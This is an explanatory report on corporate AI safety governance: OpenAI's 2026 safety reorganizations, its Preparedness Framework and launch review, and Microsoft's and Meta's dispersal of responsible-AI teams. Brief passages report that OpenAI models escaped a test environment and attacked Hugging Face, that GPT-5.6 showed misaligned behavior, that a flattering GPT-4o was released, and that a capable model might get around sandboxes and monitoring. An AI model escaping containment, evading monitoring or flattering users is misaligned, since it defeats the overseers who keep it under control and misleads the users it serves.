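| From July 2026 | Jain → Glaese → Chen → Altman |

The number of managers between OpenAI's model policy team and its chief executive rose from one at the start of 2026 to three by the end of July.

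Chen explained the move in the memo by writing that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had shortened too, so the company had bigger problems coordinating its safety work than ever before. In a statement to WIRED, he gave another reason, that safety should have an earlier and more direct part in decisions about models, products and launches.

More frequent releases are a sound but limited reason to put safety staff in the same organization as the people who train models. If a company releases a model every six months and spends four weeks checking each one after training, its safety staff can wait for the finished model and still have about five months to prepare for the next. If it releases a model every month, four weeks of checks fill the whole cycle, so they have to begin during training. Staff then need to know what the trainers plan to change,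 which is easier to learn from inside the same organization. Refusal policy benefits more than most kinds of safety work because its definitions go into the training data before post-training starts, and a team that learns of a new ability only when the model is finished won't have a definition ready.

But OpenAI chooses its own pace. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut safety testing from months to days. When Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism, asked OpenAI about this, a spokesperson said that such descriptions were not very fair and that safety practices remained rigorous. Chen's memo treats speed as a condition that safety work must adapt to. A safety lead might also want to ask whether to slow down, and that question becomes awkward to raise with the executive who sets the pace of research.

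According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, critics of the July change say that a safety team loses some of its independence when it belongs to the research organization, and finds it harder to hold up or stop a product. A disagreement between a training lead and a policy lead used to involve two parts of the company, so it could reach Altman without anyone bypassing their own manager. Now Glaese or Chen can resolve it. Most such disagreements are probably minor and better resolved that way, but a serious one could also be settled at that level without Altman learning of it.

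Companies usually have their internal auditors report to the board instead of the finance chief, because the auditors check the finance chief's work. Bookkeepers don't need the same independence. The model policy team writes definitions that trainers use, so in this respect its members are closer to bookkeepers, and they probably do their job better alongside the trainers. The evaluators who judge whether a finished model is safe enough to release are closer to auditors. Chen's argument is strongest for policy writing and the critics' argument is strongest for evaluation, but OpenAI moved both under Glaese.

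Whether this put safety staff under a capability leader depends on which manager one considers. The label only partly fits Glaese, who heads alignment research. That field tries to make models pursue what their makers intend, and its failures are safety failures, so Glaese has professional reasons to care when a model misbehaves. This mattered the week of the memo. OpenAI had just launched GPT-5.6, its best model yet at agentic coding, in which a model writes software largely by itself, and had disclosed that it showed concerning forms of misaligned behavior compared with earlier models. Written rules about users' requests do not help much with misbehavior that no user asked for, so putting alignment and Safety Systems under one person is a sensible way to deal with it.

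Even so, alignment techniques also make models follow instructions better, which customers pay for, and research comes before safety in Glaese's title. The label fits Chen much better, since he is responsible for all research and receives Glaese's recommendations.

### The August dispute over Preparedness

Jain also inherited a dispute over whether one of her teams, Preparedness, still existed. The team assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon, and designed ways to prevent them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. The report attracted much attention because OpenAI had disclosed that summer that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

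CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, a fuller account of the Financial Times story, reports that OpenAI continued the work but divided it among existing groups, with different teams responsible for areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". One source told the newspaper that staff were increasingly anxious that the company was not paying enough attention.

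OpenAI denied the report on August 18. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web. Research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom the spokesperson called "our head of safety", without the word "interim". In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologized for repeating the claim and said it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team. The Next Web left its article unchanged under a note about the denial. It admitted that it should have asked for comment first and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn the story.

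The two sides agree on most of what happened. Different senior people are responsible for biological and cyber risk. Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February, stopped running Preparedness after about five months and stayed at the company to work on AI that improves itself. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The dispute is over whether several leads with a common manager amount to a team. The case is on the border between moving a team and scattering it. The leads still share a boss, Jain, but she is also responsible for the rest of Safety Systems, and no one below her is responsible for catastrophic risk as a whole.

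The team's history helps explain why it could look disbanded to one observer and intact to another, even if little had changed. OpenAI told Obsolete in April 2025 that preparedness work was already spread over several teams dealing with capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. The team's leadership had never been stable either. Aleksander Mądry, an early head, moved to work on AI reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in spring 2025 and became what he called an intern on a healthcare team. The job then seems to have stayed empty for most of a year, until Scandinaro arrived, since SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported that OpenAI was advertising for it that December.

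The strongest reason to want a single head is that some dangers involve more than one subject. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on the most severe risks, gives an example. A model that is very good at hacking and can also pursue long tasks without supervision might get around the sandboxes and monitoring that OpenAI uses to control it. The company could then lose its ability to track every other risk, including those the biology lead handles. Jain or the committee that reviews the evidence can notice that combination, but each has many other things to look at.

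The Next Web makes a reasonable argument for the move, pointing out that many security organizations have put their analysts into the teams that build systems and considered it an improvement. Results would be the best way to judge between the arguments, but OpenAI has released too few since July to do that.

### Who can stop a launch

On paper, the 2026 moves did not change launch authority at OpenAI, which the Preparedness Framework sets separately from the reporting line. The framework's second version dates from April 15, 2025. In a May 2026 governance document for regulators, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of how it managed the most serious risks.

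The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three areas in which a model might cause or enable such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High could significantly increase an existing risk, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at Critical could create an unprecedented kind of threat, so it needs safeguards even during development.

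Before a launch, staff run automated tests in each area and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, uses the report to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, what protections exist and what risk remains. The group can then recommend the launch, ask for more evidence about the protections, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or different conditions.

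The Safety Advisory Group cannot block anything itself, and the framework commits it to recommending steps that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Its recommendations go to "OpenAI Leadership", the company executives who decide on launches, who can approve or reject them. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor from outside the company, has chaired the committee since September 2024, when Altman left it. OpenAI said at the time that the committee, with the full board, could delay a release until it was satisfied about safety.

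The argument about independence depends partly on who sits on the group. The framework does not name the members, but OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes them as internal safety leaders. If that is still true, many of them have probably worked under Chen since March. The group's first known head, Sandhini Agarwal, took over in early 2025. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that leaders would rotate after one-year terms, so her term would have ended in early 2026. She left the company in July, the same month as Heidecke, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*.

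The people who run the tests and write the reports also depend on managers who answer to Chen, and a committee can only weigh the evidence that reaches it. A report can be accurate and still describe a remaining risk in the mildest defensible words. The framework provides some protection by letting any employee request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive information, and report suspected violations. This helps someone who already suspects a problem.

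The August slowdown is the best evidence that the process still had some force after the July move. The Next Web reports that OpenAI slowed its next model early that month after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI has not said who made the decision, but it probably would not have announced the finding and slowed the model if its safety staff had lost all influence. The April 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model at Critical until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The company had expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level. Whether slowing down satisfied the rule depends on whether OpenAI had specified the safeguards by then.

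This process is of limited use to the model policy team because most of the team's work falls outside the framework. In the 2025 revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of tracked risks, saying it did not meet the definition of severe harm, and said it would handle persuasion through the Model Spec and its usage rules. It also said it would keep studying how models affect emotional well-being as part of its wider safety work. An update that answered suicidal users badly could therefore pass in all three tracked areas, and the Safety Advisory Group would have no reason to object. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o ten days after publishing the revision, and nothing in the revision would obviously have stopped that launch.

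A week after that launch, OpenAI promised to let behavior problems block a release. But it has not published a process for them equivalent to the Safety Advisory Group's, with reports, thresholds and a route to the board. A biosecurity specialist who loses an argument with a manager can still expect a committee to see the evidence, while a specialist on users in distress has to rely mostly on managers. The length of the reporting chain therefore matters more for refusal and distress policy than for catastrophic risk, although the dispute over Preparedness gave roughly the opposite impression.

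### Departures and outside evaluators, autumn 2026

In October David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years and published an essay in The Atlantic. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He blamed a broken culture rather than a missing rule, and said AI companies needed the kind of rigor found at nuclear plants. OpenAI said it was continuing to strengthen its safety and security practices.

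Chen and Robinson were both responding to OpenAI's fast releases. In his memo, Chen treated them as a reason to bring safety staff closer to the trainers. Robinson objected to the pace and to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a model, looks for problems and then improves the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's report, quotes him as arguing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow with the models. If he is right, involving safety staff earlier would catch some problems sooner but would not fix the underlying one. He is one former employee with a strong opinion, but he was unusually well placed to judge, since the person who writes a launch report learns what the testers found and how much time they had.

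His resignation followed reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. TechCrunch did not report a link between the two. Whatever the facts of the case, such dismissals can make the remaining staff more careful about what they share, and a safety team inside research relies on people being willing to raise objections with their own managers.

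Outside evaluators could help make up for a less independent safety team, because they would have no manager in Chen's organization and no launch bonus to consider. Altman said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access to evaluate OpenAI's safety. In November the company announced a pilot program, which NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found much more restrictive than that. Outside evaluators would also need to see the reports that go to the Safety Advisory Group before a launch, while the company could still act on their findings.

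## OpenAI disperses its policy research, mission and ethics staff, 2024–2026

Between October 2024 and July 2026, OpenAI broke up its policy research team and the team that promoted its mission, and apparently left the post of its only dedicated ethicist empty. It had already disbanded Superalignment, the team that studied how to control AI far more capable than people, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). By contrast, the Model Behavior researchers and the refusal-policy writers still had a team after OpenAI changed their managers.

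Most of this work did not change a reward signal or a training set, so an outsider has to trace it by where the staff went, what titles they took and who took over their subjects.

### AGI Readiness, October 2024

Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI for more than six years. He started as a policy researcher, went on to lead the company's policy research, and ended as senior advisor for AGI (artificial general intelligence) readiness, advising the company's executives and board. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that does most economically valuable work better than people. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage objected that "AGI" makes people think in yes-or-no terms. He used "readiness" to mean something more gradual, the ability to develop, release and govern increasingly capable systems safely and for general benefit. He thought neither OpenAI nor the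 world was ready yet.

Brundage's teams started OpenAI's external red teaming program, in which outside experts try to make a model misbehave. They also led work on the first several system cards, the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its models. Their papers covered the effects of language models on society, AI agents, the regulation of advanced AI, and compute governance, which uses control over computer chips to govern AI. Team member Rosie Campbell had joined OpenAI in 2021 to set up safety rules for its developer service. Under Brundage, she worked on tests for dangerous capabilities, how to govern agents, and whether digital systems could be sentient.

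Brundage announced his resignation on October 23, 2024. The reason he explained most fully was that he could no longer publish on every topic he thought important, because OpenAI had become so prominent and people examined its output from so many angles. He considered some limits reasonable and had helped write several versions of the company's rules, but he felt the limits had become too strict. He also wanted to be less biased about the industry, and he had already told the executives and the board a fair amount about the gaps he saw.

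Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, suspected a further reason for Brundage's departure. His job had narrowed over the years from safety testing and AI governance in general to superhuman AI alone, while senior hires with political experience took over nearer-term policy, which people in Silicon Valley call "getting layered". Meyer thought that losing his economists may have finally prompted him to leave. The timing fits, since Brundage wrote that they had been part of his team "until recently". But he did not mention their loss as a grievance, and his stated reasons are enough to explain the decision. However, Altman was one of those who commented on a draft of the post, so Brundage probably did not include every complaint.

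OpenAI split up the team as Brundage left. Economic Research, led by Pamela Mishkin, moved intact and kept its subject. It now reported to Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, who had worked in the Obama and Biden White Houses. Brundage was also working with Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher, to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a team Achiam was building. Everyone else went to other teams, which Brundage did not name.

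Campbell left around the end of the year. In a farewell message, she told colleagues it broke her heart a little that she could not see a place to continue her kind of work at OpenAI. She was grateful that the company had supported policy research that was "slightly weird" but would matter if AI transformed the world. She urged them to consider that the current approach to safety might not be enough for the far more powerful systems that could arrive within the decade.

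In May 2026 Elon Musk's lawyers called her as a witness in his lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, in which Musk accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. According to the California news site Piedmont Exedra, she told the jury that the team had worried particularly about concentrations of power, in which a few companies control a disproportionate share of AI capability. She thought it would be "difficult to achieve the mission without that kind of work". Under cross-examination she accepted that commercial AI products need a lot of computing power, but said the mission did not necessarily need it.

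Musk's side called Campbell as a witness because her account helped its case, so it calls for some caution. However, her testimony matches what she had told colleagues about a year and a half earlier. Brundage had written that OpenAI would distribute the staff among other teams, which sounds as though their work would go with them. Campbell's testimony adds that the company gave people the opportunity to find other jobs there, and that she found none in which she could do the work she wanted.

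### Mission Alignment, 2024 to 2026

Altman announced on September 25, 2024, that Achiam would lead Mission Alignment. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and two senior research leaders resigned the same day, and Altman admitted in a note to staff that the change was abrupt (Fortune, 2024). Achiam had joined OpenAI as an intern in 2017 and spent years as a safety researcher. According to Platformer, his new team was meant to promote the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

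The Mission Alignment team's name has confused people. OpenAI has separate staff for technical alignment research, and Mia Glaese headed that research when she took charge of the safety teams in July 2026. But Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, described Mission Alignment's job as keeping OpenAI's models safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values, so readers could easily have concluded that OpenAI had shut down its alignment research. In August 2026, six months after the team ended, Axios was still relaying a WIRED report about a messy reorganization of the teams that oversee alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models.

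*OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧* (吕, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, makes the more serious claim that Achiam lost the right to review new products before launch when the team ended. That would mean OpenAI had removed a check on its releases. But no other report supports the claim, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework assigns the review of severe risks to the Safety Advisory Group. Achiam may have had an informal say in launches as a senior safety researcher, which is different from a team having a veto.

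In February 2026 Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded Mission Alignment and transferred its seven employees to other teams. OpenAI called this a "routine reorganisation", according to Panda. That description fits the reassignment of seven people better than it fits the closure of a team about 16 months after the chief executive announced its leader.

The company also said that the staff were still doing similar work. Outsiders can't check this without knowing where the seven went, and OpenAI has not published a list. Even with a list, the claim would be hard to judge because the team's purpose was so broad. It is much harder to notice that a company has stopped promoting its mission than that a researcher has stopped maintaining a test for flattery, which would leave the next model without an up-to-date test.

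### The chief futurist and Strategic Futures

Achiam became chief futurist on February 11, 2026. OpenAI described the role as studying how AI and AGI would reshape society and producing analysis to help institutions prepare, according to *OpenAI再失一名元老！敢跟马斯克拍桌子，Anthropic创始人给他送奖杯* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 智东西. This work was close to the half of Brundage's old agenda that dealt with the world's readiness. Achiam called the role novel and experimental.

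Achiam was chief futurist for less than six months. In May he testified for OpenAI in the Musk trial, on the opposite side from Campbell. In early July he announced that he was leaving and that his last day would be July 24. He gave no specific cause, but wrote that the whole world now knew what AI could become, so he could pursue the mission outside a leading lab. Brundage had also expected to achieve more from outside, at least on policy. Both may be right, since people are more likely to trust policy advice from someone without a stake in the company. When Achiam announced his exit, OpenAI had not said whether it would appoint another chief futurist.

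The nearest thing to a successor is a new OpenAI team called Strategic Futures. Dean Ball, who had helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policies, announced in June that he would lead it. *OpenAI Taps Trump's Former AI Adviser For New Strategy Role* (2026) quotes his list of the team's subjects: catastrophic risk, recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build better AI), effects on the labor market, and relations between AI companies, governments and society. *Dean Ball*, a profile by the Revolving Door Project, which tracks movement between government and industry, adds that the team would handle both public policy, such as proposals for legislation, and "internal governance within the lab".

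Brundage had divided readiness in nearly the same way, into what the company needed to do and what the world needed to do. Ball and Achiam also had a short handover period, which gave Achiam a chance to pass on whatever remained of the earlier projects. A project that began under Brundage could have gone to Mission Alignment in late 2024, moved with Achiam into his futurist role in February 2026 and reached Ball in July. Few projects would be in good shape after three transfers in 21 months, and there is no public record of any that were.

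Strategic Futures seems to be a new team working on old subjects. Ball reports to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, while Brundage advised the executives and the board. Brundage's researchers also published papers that outsiders could check and dispute. Ball's team may do that too, but its job is to shape policy, so it will have positions to defend in Washington. Ball is not an obvious company loyalist, since Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) describes him as a vocal critic of both the industry and the government.

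Technical staff may have taken over some of the old policy research. Over the past year OpenAI has encouraged its research and policy teams to work together, and researchers including Boaz Barak and Noam Brown have said they take part in policy work. They presumably know the models better than Brundage's team did, but they also have to build models.

### The head of ethics

Chloé Bakalar joined OpenAI as AI ethics lead in August 2025 and left in July 2026 without a public announcement, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*. She had been chief ethicist at Meta, where she spent six years developing ethics programs and building their principles into products such as Instagram. At OpenAI she worked mainly on ethical approaches to model development, how people interact with AI, and the debate over machine consciousness. A person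 familiar with her role told the newspaper that she was OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist and had not been replaced.

OpenAI did not dispute this in its published reply. A spokesperson said that AI ethics "doesn’t live with one owner or team at OpenAI" and that several research teams built ethical considerations into model development. Bakalar had recently told a conference that ethics was everyone's responsibility and that no single person should be "the moral centre of an AI developer".

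But she made that remark while leading the work, as a warning to colleagues not to leave ethics to her, so she could still have wanted somebody in the post. Suppose a product team wants ChatGPT to be able to speak in the voice of a user's dead parent. Everyone in the meeting may feel some responsibility for the ethics, but an ethicist on staff has a reason to ask for a month to study how grieving people react, and the others have a reason to wait for the answer. Without an ethicist, the engineer with the strongest doubts has to do that research instead of the work their managers will judge them on.

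Other OpenAI teams work on parts of Bakalar's subject. The personality researchers in post-training study how people interact with ChatGPT, and the model policy team writes rules for users in distress. It is unknown whether anyone took over her particular questions. The Financial Times listed her exit alongside those of Achiam and Johannes Heidecke, and sources told Axios that the summer's wider run of executive departures was largely a matter of strategy before a stock market listing. OpenAI's August remark about having no single owner describes a policy if the company left the ethics post empty deliberately, but was merely convenient if it had not hired anyone yet.

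### What happens to scattered work

Companies that spread safety staff across teams argue that the work should happen everywhere instead of in a silo, as Axios reported when OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team. Critics reply that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a seat where executives make decisions. Brundage partly supported the companies' view, telling readers that they could do a lot of good at OpenAI by working on capabilities or products and using their influence to push for safety. A former policy researcher on a product team might well change more decisions than a researcher whose papers that team never reads.

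The fate of his own team's work suggests that dispersing a team does the least harm when other people need its work by a certain date. OpenAI still publishes system cards, long after the policy researchers who drove the first ones dispersed. A launch report has a deadline and an audience, and failing to produce one would be embarrassing. The economists, by contrast, did well because they kept a manager responsible for their subject.

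A paper on concentrations of power has none of these advantages. If four researchers were writing one when OpenAI split up their team, and each could now spare time for it in half of all months, at random, all four would be free together in only one month out of 16. The real odds are better, since a big launch tends to make everyone busy at once and free afterwards. But the paper was the researchers' job under their old manager, and in their new groups they would be working on it as a favor. Brundage left behind an unfinished paper of this sort, on a framework of "levels of AI", which he hoped to publish with OpenAI. A version published under another team's name would show that the work survived, but the absence of one would prove little, because researchers abandon drafts for many reasons.

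Machine consciousness is perhaps the easiest subject to follow through the reorganizations. Campbell worked on digital sentience until the end of 2024, Joanne Jang set out her view of what ChatGPT should say about being conscious while she led Model Behavior, and Bakalar worked on the wider debate until July 2026. All three have left the company. Jang's former researchers still have to decide how the model should answer when users ask whether it is conscious, because millions of people can already ask it. Whether an AI system could have interests that deserve protection is a less urgent question, since OpenAI can launch a model without answering it. The company's public job titles do not show that anyone there is now assigned to it.

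## Microsoft and Meta move responsible-AI staff into product groups, 2022–2023

Large software companies use "responsible AI" as a general name for work on whether their AI systems are fair, safe, private and hard to misuse. Microsoft and Meta, both larger than OpenAI, dispersed staff of this kind before OpenAI did. In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of its Ethics and Society team to other parts of the company, largely product teams, and in March 2023 it laid off the rest. In November 2023 Meta moved most of its Responsible AI team into generative-AI product work.

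### What Ethics and Society did

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's principles and rules, and Ethics and Society, a team inside the AI organization, helped product designers apply them. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, people would read the principles and not see how they applied to their own work. A former employee said the team explained the connection and wrote new rules for subjects that the existing ones did not cover. The team's tools included Judgment Call, a role-playing game that helped designers imagine and discuss how an AI product could do harm while it was being developed. The team published the game as part of a larger toolkit.

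By 2022 the team was working on the risks of putting OpenAI's models into Microsoft's products. One of the first was Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E to make pictures from written descriptions. In testing, a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". In a memo, the team warned that artists could lose their livelihoods and that their complaints would damage Microsoft's brand. It proposed blocking prompts that named living artists and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's own work to anyone who searched for that artist's name.

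Microsoft launched the tool in a handful of countries that October. Employees told Platformer that the company had adopted neither proposal, though the team thought these two remedies would help artists most directly. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, and that the memo had led to more work by its responsible-AI staff. Both accounts could be accurate, since the company could have made other changes.

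### The reorganization and the layoffs

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team was at its largest in 2020, with roughly 30 employees, including engineers, designers and philosophers. The October 2022 reorganization left it with about seven. In a meeting with the team, John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, said that Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, were putting very high pressure on staff to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. He said much of the team would therefore move elsewhere in the organization, according to audio obtained by Platformer.

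An employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, citing the harm the company's products had already done to society. He declined, saying that the pressures remained the same. He denied that the team was going away and said it was "evolving" toward putting more of the effort inside the product teams, while the central hub gave up some of its responsibilities.

On March 6, 2023, about five months later, he told the remaining members on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team. The company was laying off 10,000 people at the time. It was also competing hard with Google in search, and had told investors that each percentage point of the market it gained would bring in $2 billion a year. One employee thought losing the team left a gap in the overall design of AI products and exposed the business and the public to risk.

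Microsoft publicly gave a different reason. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, wrote in *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023) that the company had moved former Ethics and Society members into user research and design teams to give those teams specialist expertise. It had also invested in the team behind the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to models such as GPT-4. After those steps, she wrote, it wound down the rest of Ethics and Society, which affected seven people. She said Microsoft based the decision on its experience of which structures best get responsible-AI practices adopted.

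Montgomery's explanation is the better evidence of motive because he gave it privately, before there was any bad publicity to answer. Crampton's may still be right, since a designer with a month to finish a product will probably take more advice from a teammate than from a hub elsewhere in the company. Neither explanation shows that the transferred staff kept their old task. A former member who joined a design team might have kept raising questions like the one about artists, or might have moved on to other work, such as testing menus.

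Microsoft laid off the last of the staff whose full-time job was helping designers use its responsible-AI rules, but kept the people who wrote them. The Office of Responsible AI survived, and Platformer counted three groups still working on the subject. Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, described the laid-off group as Microsoft's central AI ethics team, which could suggest that the company had no other.

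### Did responsible-AI staffing grow?

Microsoft told Platformer that over six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. Two months after the layoffs, Crampton said that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time and the rest as a core part of another job. They worked in policy, engineering, research, sales and other functions.

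A year later, Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) put the total at over 400, more than half of them full time. The company had grown the group by 16.6% in the second half of 2023. It had hired or assigned more full-time staff to shared technical infrastructure, red teaming and judging whether products were ready to launch. It also had more than 140 "champions", employees whom senior leaders choose to help their own part of the company follow the rules. Over 50 of them had joined during 2023.

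Full-time staff grew by more than the total did. A rise of 16.6% from 350 is about 58 people, for a total of about 408. If more than half were full time, full-time staff rose from 129 to at least 205. That is an increase of at least 76, so the part-time group must have shrunk, probably because Microsoft turned some part-time roles into full-time ones. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) reports that the additions included existing employees as well as new hires, so part of the increase came from giving existing employees a new duty.

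The Center for AI Policy's *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), a critique from an advocacy group, converted Microsoft's total into about 300 full-time equivalents. It compared this with an outside estimate of 7,133 AI employees at Microsoft in March 2023 and concluded that at most about 4% of the AI workforce was working on responsibility. The conversion assumes that part-time staff spend half their hours on the subject. If they spent one day a week, the figure would be nearer 250 people, or 3.5%. The comparison is also imprecise because Microsoft's count includes salespeople and policy staff who may not be in the 7,133.

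Microsoft's claim of growth therefore holds up, but its former employees had raised a different concern. The seven people it laid off were 2% of the total, and a member who moved to a design team in 2022 would still be counted if responsible AI remained a core part of the new job. The reported growth was mostly in checking products and helping teams comply with existing rules, whereas Ethics and Society had worked earlier, when a designer could still decide to build something else.

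### Microsoft's arrangement in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft now combines responsible-AI staff inside its product groups with a central Office of Responsible AI, which sets policy and reviews releases. According to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, each division has a corporate vice president accountable for following the rules, a division lead who runs the work day to day, and lead champions who keep individual teams informed. The office defines these roles and runs the reviews of high-risk uses. An AI Red Team that operates independently of the product teams carried out 67 operations in 2024.

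Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative-AI products and features before release in the year to June 2026, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*. Employees answer a short set of factual questions about what they are building, and an internal system sends them the requirements for the product's level of risk. Products that could seriously affect people's health, rights or life opportunities go to a Sensitive Uses team for closer review. That team handled more than 450 cases in the same year, nearly a quarter of all cases submitted since 2019.

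Ten reviews a day is feasible only if most are quick. The system depends on product employees answering the first questions accurately, and on those questions covering whatever could go wrong. Ethics and Society's game, by contrast, was meant to get designers to think of harms not yet listed on any form.

Microsoft's current work on image generation shows what this approach does well. Its MAI-Image-2 model now runs in Bing Image Creator. For this model and its predecessor, the development teams named explicit violence, nudity and child safety as the key risks, and they removed such material from the training data. They tested the earlier model without filters, then with filters, then against internal and public sets of difficult prompts. It sometimes drew children when nobody had asked for them, so the teams made the child-safety filter stricter and accepted that it would block some harmless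 pictures. They also checked more than 2,000 of MAI-Image-2's images by hand.

That list of key risks does not include the harm described in the 2022 memo, imitation of living artists. Microsoft may address it elsewhere, for example through its lawyers or its published summaries of training data, and a single case study leaves a lot out. But the omission makes sense, because staff can count how often a filter fails to detect nudity, while the test results can't show the commissions an illustrator loses. The illustrator may never use Bing, so somebody at Microsoft has to raise the issue.

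The central office still writes rules for new problems. It now has a Sensitive Interactions Policy for long, personal conversations with AI, which requires measures against humanlike behavior and limits to help users avoid emotional entanglement. In 2025 it started a program to give guidance on new abilities, such as memory, before any formal policy exists. Some of what Ethics and Society did has therefore moved into the Office of Responsible AI instead of the product teams, despite what Montgomery told the staff in 2022.

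Microsoft also has a reporting line that OpenAI lacks. In 2023 Crampton reported to Brad Smith, the company's president, rather than to anyone who built models. Smith and Kevin Scott led the Responsible AI Council, the executive body that oversees the program, and still did in 2026. Scott was one of the two executives Montgomery had cited as demanding speed. His role on the council means a safety concern can reach someone able to slow a product down, but he is also among the people with the most reason to avoid doing so.

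### Meta's Responsible AI team, 2019 to 2023

Meta created its Responsible AI team in 2019 to look for problems in how the company built AI, such as training models on insufficiently diverse information, according to Startup Daily's *Not responsible*. Meta closed a separate group with a similar name, Responsible Innovation, in 2022.

In November 2023 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Meta was splitting up its Responsible AI team as well. Most members went to the generative-AI group, which Meta had formed that February to develop products. The rest went to AI infrastructure, which builds the systems and tools that other teams use to develop and run AI. Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023) attributes the change to a plan to put more resources into generative AI. TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible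 AI team* adds that Meta had laid off some of the team earlier that year.

Meta spokesperson Jon Carvill said the company would continue to invest in safe and responsible AI. IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team* reports that he also said the team's former members would "continue to support relevant cross-Meta efforts" on the subject. This commitment is weaker than it sounds, because supporting another group's work becomes a favor, as it did for OpenAI's scattered policy researchers. For example, a researcher on a chatbot team who helps Instagram check its recommendations for bias has less time for the chatbot.

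Meta reorganized its AI staff again in May 2025. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) reports that the company split one large organization into smaller teams, including one named AGI Foundations, to speed up product development. Its research unit, FAIR, stayed separate. No executives left, and no one lost a job in the change. In a memo, Chris Cox, the chief product officer, wrote that the aim was to give each group more ownership "while minimizing (but making explicit) team dependencies". This was not a promising design for the cross-Meta efforts Carvill had described, because company-wide work consists of such dependencies.

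It is unclear where Meta's former Responsible AI staff work in 2026. Some have presumably left, and others may be building safety tests for the company's newest models under titles that don't show their old team. Microsoft's arrangement may have weaknesses, but outsiders can at least describe it from its yearly reports.

### Doing this work inside a product group

Two interview studies from the period describe what responsible-AI staff gain and lose when they work close to products. Both keep the companies anonymous, so it is unclear whether any interviewees worked at Microsoft or Meta.

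For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former responsible-AI staff at technology and consulting companies. They also spent about 40 hours at public talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 engineers, product managers and researchers in the United States between February and July 2023, the months around Microsoft's layoffs. These interviewees came from eight companies, half from social media firms and half from firms that sell to businesses. All had done ethics work meant to change products.

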